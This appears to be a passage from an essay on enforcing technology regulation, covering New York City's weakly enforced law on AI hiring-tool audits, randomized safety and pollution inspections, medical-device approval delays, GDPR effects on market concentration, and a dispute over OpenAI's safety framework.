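The city had taken no enforcement action by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). State auditors then examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary of their findings, city officials had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and identified one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 possible violations. The auditors also found that city officials hadn't used their workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

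The head of the department had partly explained this in June 2025, when she told the city council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints. That is weak evidence that employers were complying, because the state auditors found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department, and applicants are unlikely to know that a program rejected them. After the audit, the department agreed to train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

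The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service reported that others had become wary of them. Applicants may have benefited if those tools were biased, but nobody measured how the people who replaced the software treated applicants, so it is unknown whether the law reduced discrimination.

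### When inspections work

California's workplace safety inspections provide much better evidence about enforcement. In some dangerous industries, the state randomly chose which workplaces to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they report that injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. They found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

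More inspections don't always help, however. Esther Duflo and her colleagues arranged for the pollution regulator in Gujarat to double its inspections of some factories, chosen at random, but compliance improved only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator kept its serious penalties for the worst polluters, which its inspectors were already fairly good at finding, so most of the extra visits went to factories that it was never going to punish.

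An AI regulator could learn from both experiments. The Californian inspectors knew how to recognise the hazards they were looking for, such as an unguarded machine, and could order the employer to fix them. New York's officials missed most of the problems in the audits they read, and the law doesn't let them act on a low ratio. Training would help them spot problems, but they would need a new law to act on a low ratio.

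### The case for and against bureaucracy

Critics of bureaucracy complain most about delay. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to American regulators waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than later companies did. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they couldn't afford the wait. A seven-month delay would be worse for a frontier model than for a pacemaker, since competitors might release two better models in that time. But it would also give testers more time to find a dangerous ability, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often they find one.

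Stern's results also support the case for good administration. Approval became considerably faster once regulators published clear guidelines for a type of device, and the extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was. Much of the delay seems to have come from companies and officials not knowing what evidence was enough. Cutting the number of officials would probably make this worse, because fewer would be left to write the guidelines.

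Another complaint is that large companies benefit from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. There is good evidence from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The AI Act could have a similar effect on the market for hiring tools if employers decide that a well-known vendor is the safest choice.

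New York's experience supports the complaint about box-ticking. Officials confirmed that documents existed but missed most of the faults in them. Defenders can rightly reply that the city tried to enforce the law with almost no resources, but a legislature that passes a testing law can easily leave its enforcers just as poorly resourced.

Defenders also argue that records make it possible to prove fault. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Without a published framework, the group would have had nothing to compare the release with. The dispute also shows why vague promises are safer for a company, since it is harder to prove that the company broke them.

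Someone has to be able to interpret such records. California is acquiring at least some of the necessary expertise. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report about the state's law, now works at the state office that receives companies' incident reports. In Europe, records will soon be more useful to injured people. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement. A patient whose tumour the scan-reading software missed would have a much better chance of winning in court without having to explain how the software works.

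Enforcement also affects fairness between companies. Careful testing costs money, and a company that pays for it can lose sales to one that doesn't. A rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage, as long as somebody enforces it. A testing law that nobody enforces can leave careful companies worse off than having no law. In New York, employers that published their audits gave lawyers figures to use against them, while employers that didn't publish faced almost no risk of a fine.
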